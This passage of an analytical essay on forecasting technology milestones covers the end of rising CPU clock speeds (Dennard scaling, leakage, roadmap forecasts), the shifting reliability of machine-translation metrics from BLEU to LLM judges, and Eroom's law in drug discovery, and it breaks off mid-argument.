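Each further shortening of the stages also brought a smaller gain. Each stage needs a small circuit to hold its result, and that circuit takes two or three gate delays however short the stage is. Three gate delays take up 12% of a 26-delay cycle but 23% of a 13-delay cycle.

Half of the growth therefore had an end date that anyone could calculate without fitting a curve. The roadmap accounted for this. From the 90-nanometre generation, due in 2004, it projected that clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistor speeds, and its forecast for 2007 to 2016 grows by about 17% a year. (Designers later got down to 12 gate delays, slightly below the supposed floor, but this added only another third in speed.) The forecast still failed, because the gain from smaller transistors depended on keeping them cool.

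### Dennard scaling

*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that a chip would eventually melt if it held ever more transistors and each gave off as much heat as before. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues published rules for shrinking transistors without this problem. Under these rules, now called Dennard scaling, smaller transistors run faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant.

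The reason lies in the formula for dynamic power, the power that a circuit uses in switching:

power ∝ C V² f

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuit must move at a given voltage. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4. The capacitance of each transistor falls by the same factor, and the frequency can rise by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. If the voltage also falls by a factor of 1.4, V² halves, and each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre doesn't change.

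If the voltage stays fixed, nothing offsets the extra transistors. The last column below uses the 2001 roadmap's figures for what chip makers had actually been doing.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed | Actual practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | same | × 0.72 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
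| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | about the same |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | same | × 2 | about × 2 |

With each generation, chip makers had lowered the voltage to 0.85 times its previous value, instead of the 0.7 that Dennard's rules called for, and had doubled the frequency, instead of raising it by the 1.4 times the rules allowed. Power per unit of area therefore doubled each generation, even though the voltage was still falling. Part of the rise in clock speeds came from letting chips run hotter, which could continue only until coolers reached their limit. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) showed that chips from the 0.6-micron generation already gave off more heat per square centimetre than the coil of a hot plate.

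### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor will switch more slowly.

But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By Borkar's figures, each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten in a chip at 100 °C. He started from a threshold of 450 millivolts and assumed a cut of 15% per generation, so the first cut is 68 millivolts and raises the leakage nearly fivefold. After allowing for the extra transistors and the lower supply voltage, he expected the power that a whole chip lost to leakage to grow about five times per generation. At that rate, 1 watt becomes 125 watts in three generations, while the power that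 does useful work stays the same. Leakage also rises with temperature, so a leaking chip heats up and leaks more.

Borkar explained in ACM Queue that lowering the voltage further is pointless once leakage makes up about half of a chip's power. Pentium 4 chips approached that level. The hardware review site AnandTech reported around early 2005 that the 3.8 GHz version used up to 115 watts and lost 35 to 50% of it to leakage.

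The industry had counted on voltages continuing to fall. In a lecture, *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Andrew Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed planned voltages for fast processors of 0.7 volts in 2007 and 0.4 volts in 2016. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) replaced those figures with 1.1 and 0.8 volts. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at the same frequency a 2007 chip would use two and a half times as much dynamic power as the 2001 plan implied.

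### The forecasts and what happened

| Year | 2001 roadmap (GHz) | 2007 roadmap (GHz) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| 2022 | – | 14.3 |

Intel's fastest processor in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz. The company had doubled the Pentium 4's clock speed in two years, to 3.06 GHz in November 2002, and then took two and a half years to raise it another 25%. It had designed the last major version, Prescott, to reach 5 GHz, and expected later designs to approach 10 GHz. In October 2004, Silicon Semiconductor passed on reports that Intel had dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium and would seek better performance from larger on-chip memory and from dual-core chips, which put two slower processors on one piece of silicon.

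The roadmap took longer to change. In July 2005, nine months after those reports, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments described the next edition as "significantly more aggressive" on several scaling targets, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). That edition projected clock speeds growing 17% a year until 2022. The roadmap kept that rate until 2007, when it was cut to 8% to keep chips within about 200 watts.

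Even 8% was far too high. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, and the fastest desktop processors of 2026 still run at around 6 GHz. Clock speeds have risen by about 60% since 2005 and have yet to reach the figure the 2001 roadmap gave for 2007.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Intel's engineers described the problem years in advance. In 1999, Borkar calculated that if trends continued, a processor would use 2,000 watts in 2010, or 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. Chips in 1999 used about 100 watts, and he thought 100 to 200 was realistic, which left room for power to double only once.

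Patrick Gelsinger, also of Intel, made the same point to a conference of chip designers in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001). He called the projected power prohibitive for any practical use and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. He proposed several remedies, including putting more than one processor on a chip. Yet he ended by predicting that the microprocessor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz, roughly where the old trend led.

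Gelsinger had a reason to distrust caution, although his lack of it looks careless now. In 1989 he and colleagues had extended 20 years of data and forecast that processors would run at over 250 MHz in 2000. People thought this bold, but the Pentium 4 came out that year at 1.5 GHz, six times as fast. Clock speeds had also stalled before. They flattened in the mid-1980s and rose again when the industry switched to CMOS, a kind of circuit that uses less power. Naffziger (2006), looking back after the second stall, noted that new technology had rescued designers from earlier power crises. This time no new kind of circuit was ready to replace CMOS.

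The roadmap's 2001 edition contains a similar mismatch. It gives three reasons why clock speeds could not go on doubling with each generation, all concerning the pipeline. On the next page, it warns that processors built with existing methods would exceed the power limit of their packaging more than twentyfold by 2016. The 2001 edition thus had all the facts needed to identify total chip power as a separate limit on clock speed, but the roadmap did not treat it as one until the 2007 edition.

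Part of the difficulty is that the formula for power shows that something has to change, but not what. In 1999 Borkar expected chip makers to hold power down by making smaller chips and continuing to lower the voltage, and his projections assumed that frequency would keep doubling. AnandTech predicted in its 2005 review that better materials would stop leakage from holding back progress. Intel expected one of these materials to cut the leakage through a transistor's insulating layer more than a hundredfold, but it does little to reduce the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, and that current is what kept the voltage from falling further.

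A careful reader in 2001 could therefore have known that the doubling would end in about 2004, and that power left little room for growth afterward. The exact speed at which the curve would flatten was much harder to guess. A fair forecast would have been a wide range with a good chance of almost no growth. The roadmap group already had a scenario roughly at the bottom of that range. It dates from 2000, appears in Kahng's slides, and assumes smaller transistors but no other innovation, with 1.7 GHz in 2005 and 4.8 GHz in 2014. The 2005 figure was much too low, but the 2014 figure was far closer to the truth than the official figures.

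Past data gave almost no warning of the slowdown. Until late 2002 the points lay on or above the trend line, so an S-curve fitted to them would have shown no bend. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* revisits a general claim that trends stop suddenly and because of physical constraints. It finds this still largely true, but adds that the details matter more than expected, since improvement in computer memory slowed abruptly but did not stop. Clock speeds followed much the same pattern.

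It would have helped to write the growth in clock speed as a product of its causes and ask how much further each could go. The causes were shorter pipeline stages, faster transistors and hotter chips, and in 2001 the first and third were nearly exhausted. This method works best when someone has measured the limits, as chip engineers had. When nobody knows the limits, it still shows which causes must continue for the forecast to hold.

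### Targets and predictions

It may be unfair to call the 2001 roadmap a failed forecast. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who helped to write it, describe it as an attempt by 839 experts to agree on what research the industry would need over 15 years. A new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, materials and packaging, all ready at about the same time, so the companies that make them need a common target. Such a target can be useful even if the industry probably won't reach it. Preparing for 5 GHz and getting 4 wastes some of the suppliers' money, but that does less harm than holding everybody back by preparing for 4 when 5 was possible.

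The roadmap coloured table cells red where nobody knew how to manufacture what they called for, and warned that treating every figure as sure to happen would be "a serious mistake". But its foreword says that it "predicts the main trends" of the industry. Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the tensions in the project, and joked that the drivers of earlier roadmaps had looked mostly in the rear-view mirror.

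Engineers mistook an extrapolation of past clock speeds for a requirement that future transistors had to meet. According to the 2001 ITRS chapter, this led to designs with very thin insulation and large leakage currents. Meeting the requirement made the power problem worse.

A forecast's good record deserves less weight when the forecast is also a target. If hundreds of companies plan around a curve, their planning helps keep it rising, so years of accurate figures partly reflect that effort and are a weaker guide to what will happen when it meets a physical limit. Someone who finds a number in an industry plan should ask whether the planners know of a way to reach it.

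This defence applies better to the roadmap than to Intel. Gelsinger called his figure of 20 to 30 GHz a prediction, and Intel built Prescott believing it would reach 5 GHz.

### Faster computers by another route

After 2004, chip makers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, partly to save power. Two cores at half the frequency can in principle do the same work as one at full frequency. If they also run at half the voltage, then by the formula for power each uses an eighth as much, so the pair uses a quarter. Nobody could halve the voltage by then, but a core running below its top speed does need a somewhat lower voltage.

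Extra cores were also a better use of transistors. By a rule of thumb named after Fred Pollack of Intel, doubling the logic in a single processor makes it only about 40% faster. Borkar estimated that two smaller processors could deliver 70 to 80% more performance.

They deliver it only if the software can divide its work between them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share p of a program's running time can be split evenly among n cores, and the rest has to run on one core, then

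speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If a program runs for 100 minutes on one core and 90 of those minutes can be divided among cores, it needs 10 + 45 = 55 minutes on two cores and 10 + 9 = 19 minutes on ten, a speed-up of about 5.3. On a thousand cores it needs just over 10 minutes. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, because the other 10 minutes of work can't be divided. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* lists this limit, known as Amdahl's law, among those that chip designers now have to work around. The same arithmetic applies to bottlenecks in the economy.

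A faster clock had sped up every program, including old ones that nobody had updated. Programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from more cores, and some of it could not be divided between cores. AnandTech gave an extreme example in Sun's Niagara, a server chip that could run 32 streams of instructions at once. In Sun's own demonstration, it was more than four times slower than a conventional processor on a program with only one stream.

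Graphics processors suit work that can be divided into parts and done at the same time. To draw a picture, a computer does nearly the same calculation for millions of separate points, so a chip can divide almost all of the work among thousands of simple cores and finish it very quickly. Training a neural network also consists mostly of arithmetic that can be divided this way. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models the speed of these chips from the size of their transistors and the number of their cores, without using clock speed as a separate factor. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI models, has nearly 17,000 cores and runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of Intel's best chip of 2005.

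In 2001, Gelsinger predicted that chips in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz, contain a billion transistors and perform a trillion operations a second. The last two predictions came true early, but clock speeds fell far short. Young's figures include a chip with 1.7 billion transistors in 2005, and graphics processors passed a trillion operations a second in 2008 at clock speeds below 1 GHz. That much computing did not require a high clock speed, provided the work could be divided. For programs that run as a single stream, performance fell short of the forecast by almost as much as clock speed did.

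## Checking that the score still measures the goal: machine translation

The milestone for machine translation was a translation as good as a professional's. For most of two decades, researchers measured their progress towards it with BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 1. Unlike clock speeds, which visibly flattened, these scores kept rising. The translations kept improving too, but how well the scores tracked their quality changed several times.

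### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a candidate translation with one or more human reference translations. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. The precision for each length is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it appears in a single reference. Without this limit, called clipping, a candidate that repeated the word "the" fifteen times would have perfect single-word precision.

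A very short candidate can also reach high precision by leaving out everything difficult. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero.

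Suppose the 15-word reference is "the minister said on Monday that the treaty was not signed before the summer recess" and a candidate copies it but drops "not".

| Length of run | Runs that match | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 14 of 14 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 12 of 13 | 0.92 |
| 3 words | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| 4 words | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |

The geometric mean is 0.865 and the brevity penalty is 0.931, so the candidate scores 0.81, although it reverses the news.

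A second candidate reads "according to the minister, who spoke on Monday, the treaty remained unsigned when the summer recess began". It gets the meaning right, but it has no run of four words in common with the reference, so it scores zero. (Software often replaces a zero count with a small fraction when it scores a single sentence. One common version of this fix gives the paraphrase about 0.14.)

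BLEU also checks word order only within runs of four words. Swapping the two halves of the first candidate gives "signed before the summer recess the minister said on Monday that the treaty was", which still scores 0.81. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) counted such rearrangements for real machine output. One translation of 18 words and punctuation marks could be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score, and some longer ones in more than 10⁷³ ways.

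These examples are a little unfair to BLEU, because its designers meant it for whole test sets. It pools the counts from hundreds of sentences, so one missing "not" hardly changes the score, and a good paraphrase that lowers one system's score is likely to be matched by a similar case in another's output. This averaging works as long as the systems make similar kinds of errors and choose their words in similar ways.

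### Why researchers adopted it

In 2002, an IBM team led by Kishore Papineni published BLEU, a metric that could score machine translations almost instantly. Until then, developers had to pay people to read the output to find out whether a change had helped, which was too slow and expensive to do after every small adjustment.

The team's evidence that BLEU tracked quality came from five sets of English translations of the same Chinese news, three by commercial programs and two by human translators. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 for raters who read only the English and 0.96 for bilingual raters. But there were only five data points, and they fell into two groups that were far apart. The best program scored 0.09 and the better human translator scored 0.26, so almost any sensible measure would have correlated highly with the ratings.

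The same experiment showed that BLEU has no fixed score that marks human quality. The translator who scored 0.26 against two references scored 0.35 against four, because more references give more chances of a match. A forecaster extending the BLEU trend to "human level" would first have had to choose a test set and a number of references.

BLEU nevertheless spread quickly. An annual US government evaluation used it alongside human raters, and in 2003 researchers began tuning their systems' internal settings directly to raise BLEU scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues complained that by 2006 conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on BLEU alone, without including any translated sentences.

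### The upset of 2005

In the Arabic–English part of the government's 2005 evaluation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among the machine's suggestions for each phrase and then edited the result, so its wording differed from that of the other systems. In a sentence about Iran's foreign minister, it used "not attend" a conference where the reference translation used "boycott". Raters gave that sentence 4 or 5 out of 5. Another entry, which ranked second by BLEU, omitted the boycott from the same sentence. It had about as many matching n-grams, but raters gave it 2 or 3.

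Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted BLEU against human scores for seven entries. Across all seven, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in how much of the meaning the translations kept. Without the edited entry, it accounted for 87%. For fluency, removing that entry raised the figure from practically zero to 74%.

The other six entries all built translations from phrases found in the same collection of translated documents, and developers had tuned most of these systems to BLEU. BLEU still ranked the six well, so tuning alone had not broken its link with quality by 2005. The link failed when the comparison included a different kind of translation.

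A second experiment tested this on three fully automatic systems. One was Systran, a commercial program that used rules written by linguists, and the other two were statistical. The researchers deliberately weakened one statistical system by training it on one sixty-fourth of the data, which lowered its BLEU score to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated the quality of Systran's translations.

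The study still recommended BLEU for following small changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning settings until a better measure came along. Development teams do these tasks every day, so a score that is easy to compute and usually accurate for them is very useful. But the study also warned that researchers may have dropped good ideas, such as using grammar or resolving ambiguous words, because BLEU did not rise when they tried them.

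A long-range forecast has to compare very different kinds of system, and according to the study, BLEU is unsuitable for that. The leading systems rarely work the same way for ten or twenty years. In the mid-2010s, for example, translation moved from phrase-based systems to neural networks, so a BLEU curve that spans the change compares scores from both kinds.

### Outliers and habits

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined how much BLEU's reputation rested on easy comparisons. They took systems from WMT, the annual conference at which researchers compare translation systems, removed those with unusually high or low human scores, and recalculated the correlations between metric and human scores. Many fell sharply, because a few very bad systems had inflated them. Any metric can tell a broken system from a working one, but researchers mostly need to choose between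 two good ones, and a high overall correlation gives little assurance that a metric can help them do so.

Metrics newer than BLEU can have the same problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) includes both human scores and an automatic ranking based on several newer metrics. For translation from English into Chinese, the correlation between the two is 0.74 across 18 machine systems, but it drops to 0.39 without the four systems that people rated lowest. For Czech into Ukrainian, the correlation is still 0.82 after the same exclusion, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

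Most researchers went on using BLEU regardless. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 99% reported BLEU, and 74% used no other automatic metric. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better. The review also found that a growing share of papers based their conclusions on BLEU differences alone, without human raters or a test of statistical significance. Researchers who keep using an old metric can compare their results with everyone's earlier ones, while a newcomer who switches no longer can.

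### The claim of human parity

Human ratings, the usual remedy for a doubtful metric, can also mislead. In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Bilingual raters had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the team defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

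Half of the test sentences were originally written in Chinese. The other half came from English articles translated into Chinese, so the system was in effect translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Graham, Haddow and Koehn separated the two halves in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020).

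| Where the test sentences came from | Best Microsoft system | Human translation | Different sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written in Chinese | 64.8 | 67.1 | 92 |
| Translated into Chinese from English | 73.8 | 70.0 | 89 |
| Both together | 69.0 | 68.5 | 181 |

The machine beat the human translator only on sentences that had been translated into Chinese. On the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translator was ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin, and 92 sentences are too few to settle which was better. Microsoft had collected 828 ratings of these sentences for each system, about nine per sentence, but extra ratings of the same sentences reveal little about how a system handles others. Microsoft defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, so parity is easier to reach on a small test, where fewer differences are significant.

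Two other groups re-tested the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the machine's output with the human version, using only text that was originally Chinese. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. Many errors show up only when sentences are read together. For example, Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a machine that translates one sentence at a time may call the same official "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next.

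Toral and colleagues (2018) showed raters the sentences in their original order and compared professional translators with non-experts. The professionals agreed with one another more often and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translations ranked higher. Graham and colleagues point out that both re-tests also had weaknesses. Raters ranked translations against each other, a method that WMT had abandoned partly because raters often disagreed, and neither team calculated how large a sample it needed.

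The choice of human translator mattered as well. Microsoft commissioned new translations for its test. The reference translations that WMT supplied with the same articles scored only 62.0, well below the machine. Researchers could therefore have reported that the same output was better than, equal to or worse than a human translator's.

In 2019, WMT stopped using test sentences that were originally written in the target language and then translated into the source language. These sentences had distorted BLEU even more than human ratings. Graham and colleagues ranked competing systems separately on the half of older WMT tests made up of such sentences and on the half originally written in the source language. In a bad case, the two human rankings had a correlation of 0.70. The worst case for BLEU was 0.11.

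### The metrics that replaced BLEU

BLEU's main successors are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22, from 2022, scores a candidate translation using the source text and a reference translation. Unlike BLEU, it can recognise a paraphrase. But its developers trained it on ratings that WMT had collected mainly between 2017 and 2019, so it learned to judge quality mostly from the output of much weaker systems.

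Developers soon began training translation systems to score well on the new metrics. In WMT's 2025 comparison, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of 16 language pairs, but human raters gave it the top score among the machines for only one. Its developers had trained it partly with scores from xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, and from a language model that grades translations. This looks like an example of Goodhart's law. Kocmi and colleagues think the training may explain the discrepancy, and they saw similar drops for other systems whose developers had used metrics for training or to pick the best of several drafts.

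The most extreme case was Egyptian Arabic. On a scale where 0 meant broken and 66 meant good, raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a score of 3.2 and GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0, while the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 well behind. Several other systems with good automatic ranks also scored below 4, perhaps because they wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Still, Shy-hunyuan-MT was a strong system that people rated among the best few for Chinese, Russian, Czech and Korean. Optimising for metrics probably helped it there, but it also meant the metrics could no longer show how the system compared with its rivals.

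Optimisation is unlikely to be the only reason the learned metrics faltered. The organisers had also chosen harder and longer texts that year and added new languages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics on the same translations in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Large language models were best at telling which system was better overall. For single passages, older methods not trained on human ratings ranked highest, ahead of the trained metrics that had recently led. The organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it.

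A year later the order had changed again. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 test of metrics. In the table below, a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement with human raters.

| Metric | Method | Comparing systems | Scoring passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General language model asked to grade | 0.924 | 0.736 |
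| chrF | Shared sequences of letters | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU applied to pieces of words | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | Later network of the same family | 0.822 | 0.540 |

A close relative of BLEU now compares systems better than the neural networks that replaced BLEU, partly because the test has changed. According to WMT (2026), the 2026 references were machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and checked. Comparing a system's wording with good machine output, rather than with one translator's free choice of words, may favour metrics that count matches.

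Many developers have therefore switched to language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, notes that xCOMET and MetricX, another trained metric, no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade translations instead. These judges need checking too. Tencent scores its models with its own method, TransRubric, which averages the grades of two language models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also has the highest average score as a translator when it uses extended reasoning. Under a second method with a different model as judge, it ranks behind systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. The gaps under the second method are small, but a judge that gives higher grades to its own style would produce this pattern.

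### How close machines are to professionals

WMT's 2025 human evaluation included a professional translation for 15 of its 16 language pairs. At least one machine translation system scored significantly higher than the professional translation in nine of those 15 pairs, and the professional translation was in the top group in the other six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. The table shows a selection of the results. Different raters scored each language, so scores are comparable only within a row.

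| From English into | Professional | Best machine | Machine ranked first by metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

The claim that machines have surpassed people in translation would be correct but nearly meaningless for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The best machine system formally beat the professional translator, but raters considered both translations close to broken, and they agreed with one another less than in any other language for which the organisers measured agreement.

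Kocmi and colleagues add that their professionals' work did not go through the checks a publisher or a court would require. Raters may also like the style of machine translations. Literary texts got the highest scores, possibly because raters who look for errors will approve of a clean translation that has lost the author's voice. Average scores also don't show how much quality varies between passages. For most passages at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the best system often scored below 90.

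By September 2026, the leading systems had mostly "solved" one widely used WMT test from 2024, according to *North Small Translate*. Such a test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate systems. Tencent tested translation between Chinese and 64 less widely supported languages. Its previous model scored 64 out of 100 on TransRubric, its new one scored 92, and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well as it does in more common languages. These results suggest that the gap between languages is closing fast, but Lavie and colleagues found that automatic metrics agreed poorly with human judgments in languages with little written data, so the most impressive gains are in the languages where the scores are least reliable.

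Everyday use is harder than the standard tests. Tencent examined 5,000 real translation jobs and found that 56% of its previous model's outputs contained at least one accuracy problem and 21% omitted or added something. Its new model cuts the share of outputs with mistranslations by 43%. WMT (2025) described general translation between major languages as nearly human, but said that consistent terminology in science, finance and law was "far from being solved".

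In 2026, then, machine translations of ordinary text in major languages are at least as good as the professional translations that researchers commission for their tests. This creates a new problem for any metric that relies on a human reference, because a machine translation that improves on the reference will also differ from it and may lose points. *REBEAL* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice".

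### Re-measuring the link

Before extrapolating a rising score, a reader should find out when somebody last compared it with the goal, and on which systems. BLEU's good results in 2002 came from tests on weak translation programs and two human translators, so they gave little reason to trust it on neural systems 15 years later. COMET-22 had much better evidence, but that also became outdated within a few years.

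A useful comparison of scores with human ratings should cover the best current systems, because a correlation that depends on bad systems won't help judge the next advance. It should include at least one system that works differently from the rest and one whose developers did not optimise for the score. The raters should be experts who don't know which system produced which output. They should see the material as a user would, which for translation means complete documents originally written in the source language. If they prefer the system with the higher score, the trend in scores is still evidence about progress toward the goal.

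One or two raters are not enough to check a translation score. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 texts, then had experts revise the scores to decide which translation in each pair was better. On average, an annotator's original scores agreed with the experts' decision on only 55% of pairs, while TransRubric's agreed on 60%. TransRubric also gave much the same score when it graded a translation repeatedly, but that doesn't show the score was right.

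Good comparisons therefore take a lot of human work. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on the reference translations for WMT's 2026 conference, reports that that year's human evaluation covered 48 systems and more than 102,000 annotated items. WMT had announced in its call for entries that it would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems people should rate. A forecaster can't repeat work on that scale but can look up the latest results. If the last comparison is several years old or covers only weak systems, extending the curve may still give a good estimate of the future score, but predicting when the milestone will be reached requires new evidence that the score still tracks human ratings.

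## Checking whether one faster step speeds the whole: drug discovery

Drug companies learned to make and test chemical compounds far faster and more cheaply. These gains were unambiguous, unlike gains in BLEU score, a doubtful measure of translation quality. The companies hoped to get more new medicines for the same money, but research spending per new drug rose about a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010.

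### From target to approved drug

A project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body or in a germ that researchers hope a drug can act on to treat a disease. They screen large numbers of compounds to find a few that affect it. Chemists then make many variants of the best ones, and the team tests the most promising in cells and animals. Trials in people follow. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

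All this takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, and only about one in ten drugs that enter Phase I gets approval. About three quarters of the money is spent on drugs that fail.

The early steps improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, collected these figures:

| Work | Metric | Gain |
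| --- | --- | --- |
| Making compounds | Drug-like molecules per chemist per year | Perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Screening | Cost of testing a set of compounds against a protein | Tenfold lower since the mid-1990s |
| Finding targets | Speed of DNA sequencing | Over a billionfold since the 1970s |
| Studying targets | Working hours to calculate a protein's structure | At least a thousandfold fewer in 50 years |

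The first human genome sequence took more than ten years and $3 billion. By the time *Managing risks in drug discovery* was published, a laboratory could sequence a genome in a few days for about $1,000, a three-million-fold drop in cost.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development (R&D). The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

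Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that approvals of new drugs stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010. Nearly all of the decline in productivity therefore came from higher spending, which must have grown by about 8% a year faster than inflation.

Bottlenecks partly explain why speeding up some steps improved the whole process so little, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computing. If making and screening compounds takes three years of a twelve-year process, doing both instantly still leaves nine. But speeding up one step doesn't make the others a hundred times more expensive, so either something else must have been getting worse or the faster steps were less useful than they looked.

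### Proposed causes

The 2012 paper named four causes, including competition from existing drugs, which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' catalogue and anyone could get the old recordings almost free. Medicine works a little like this because patents expire and generics often sell for about a tenth of the branded price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%. Companies therefore move to diseases without good cheap drugs, such as advanced Alzheimer's, and these tend to be those where their methods have worked worst.

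Regulators have also become more cautious. They tend to tighten the rules after a drug does harm and rarely loosen them. Since 1962, for example, American law has required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today.

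The other two causes lie within the companies. Managers added staff and money to try to beat their rivals. They also put too much faith in basic science and mass screening, expecting large amounts of data about genes and proteins to raise the odds that a drug would work.

A good explanation has to account for a very large change that built up over decades. The growing stock of generics fits that pattern well, and so does tighter regulation if the rules tightened gradually, but a single law would have produced a single jump. Scannell and Bosley think the simpler, popular explanation that researchers found the easy drugs first is often circular, because its supporters judge how easy the remaining discoveries are by how productive research has been. They looked instead at the tests researchers use to choose between compounds.

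### Why a slightly better test can beat a much bigger search

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate drug has a true value to patients, which nobody knows in advance, and a score on some test, such as a laboratory screen or an experiment on mice. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two. A test with a validity of 1 ranks candidates exactly as trials in patients would, and one with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

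The model assumes that true values and scores both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. If a candidate scores s on a test with validity ρ, then

expected true value = ρ × s

spread around that value = √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to become a drug. If quality follows a bell curve, the bar is 3.09 standard deviations above average. A laboratory tests 10,000 candidates for each one it picks, so its picks score an average of 3.96 standard deviations above the mean on the test. If the test has a validity of 0.4, a pick's expected true value is only 1.58, well below the bar. True values vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the pick has about a 5% chance of clearing the bar.

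The laboratory can now buy equipment that tests 40 times as many candidates, or it can improve the test.
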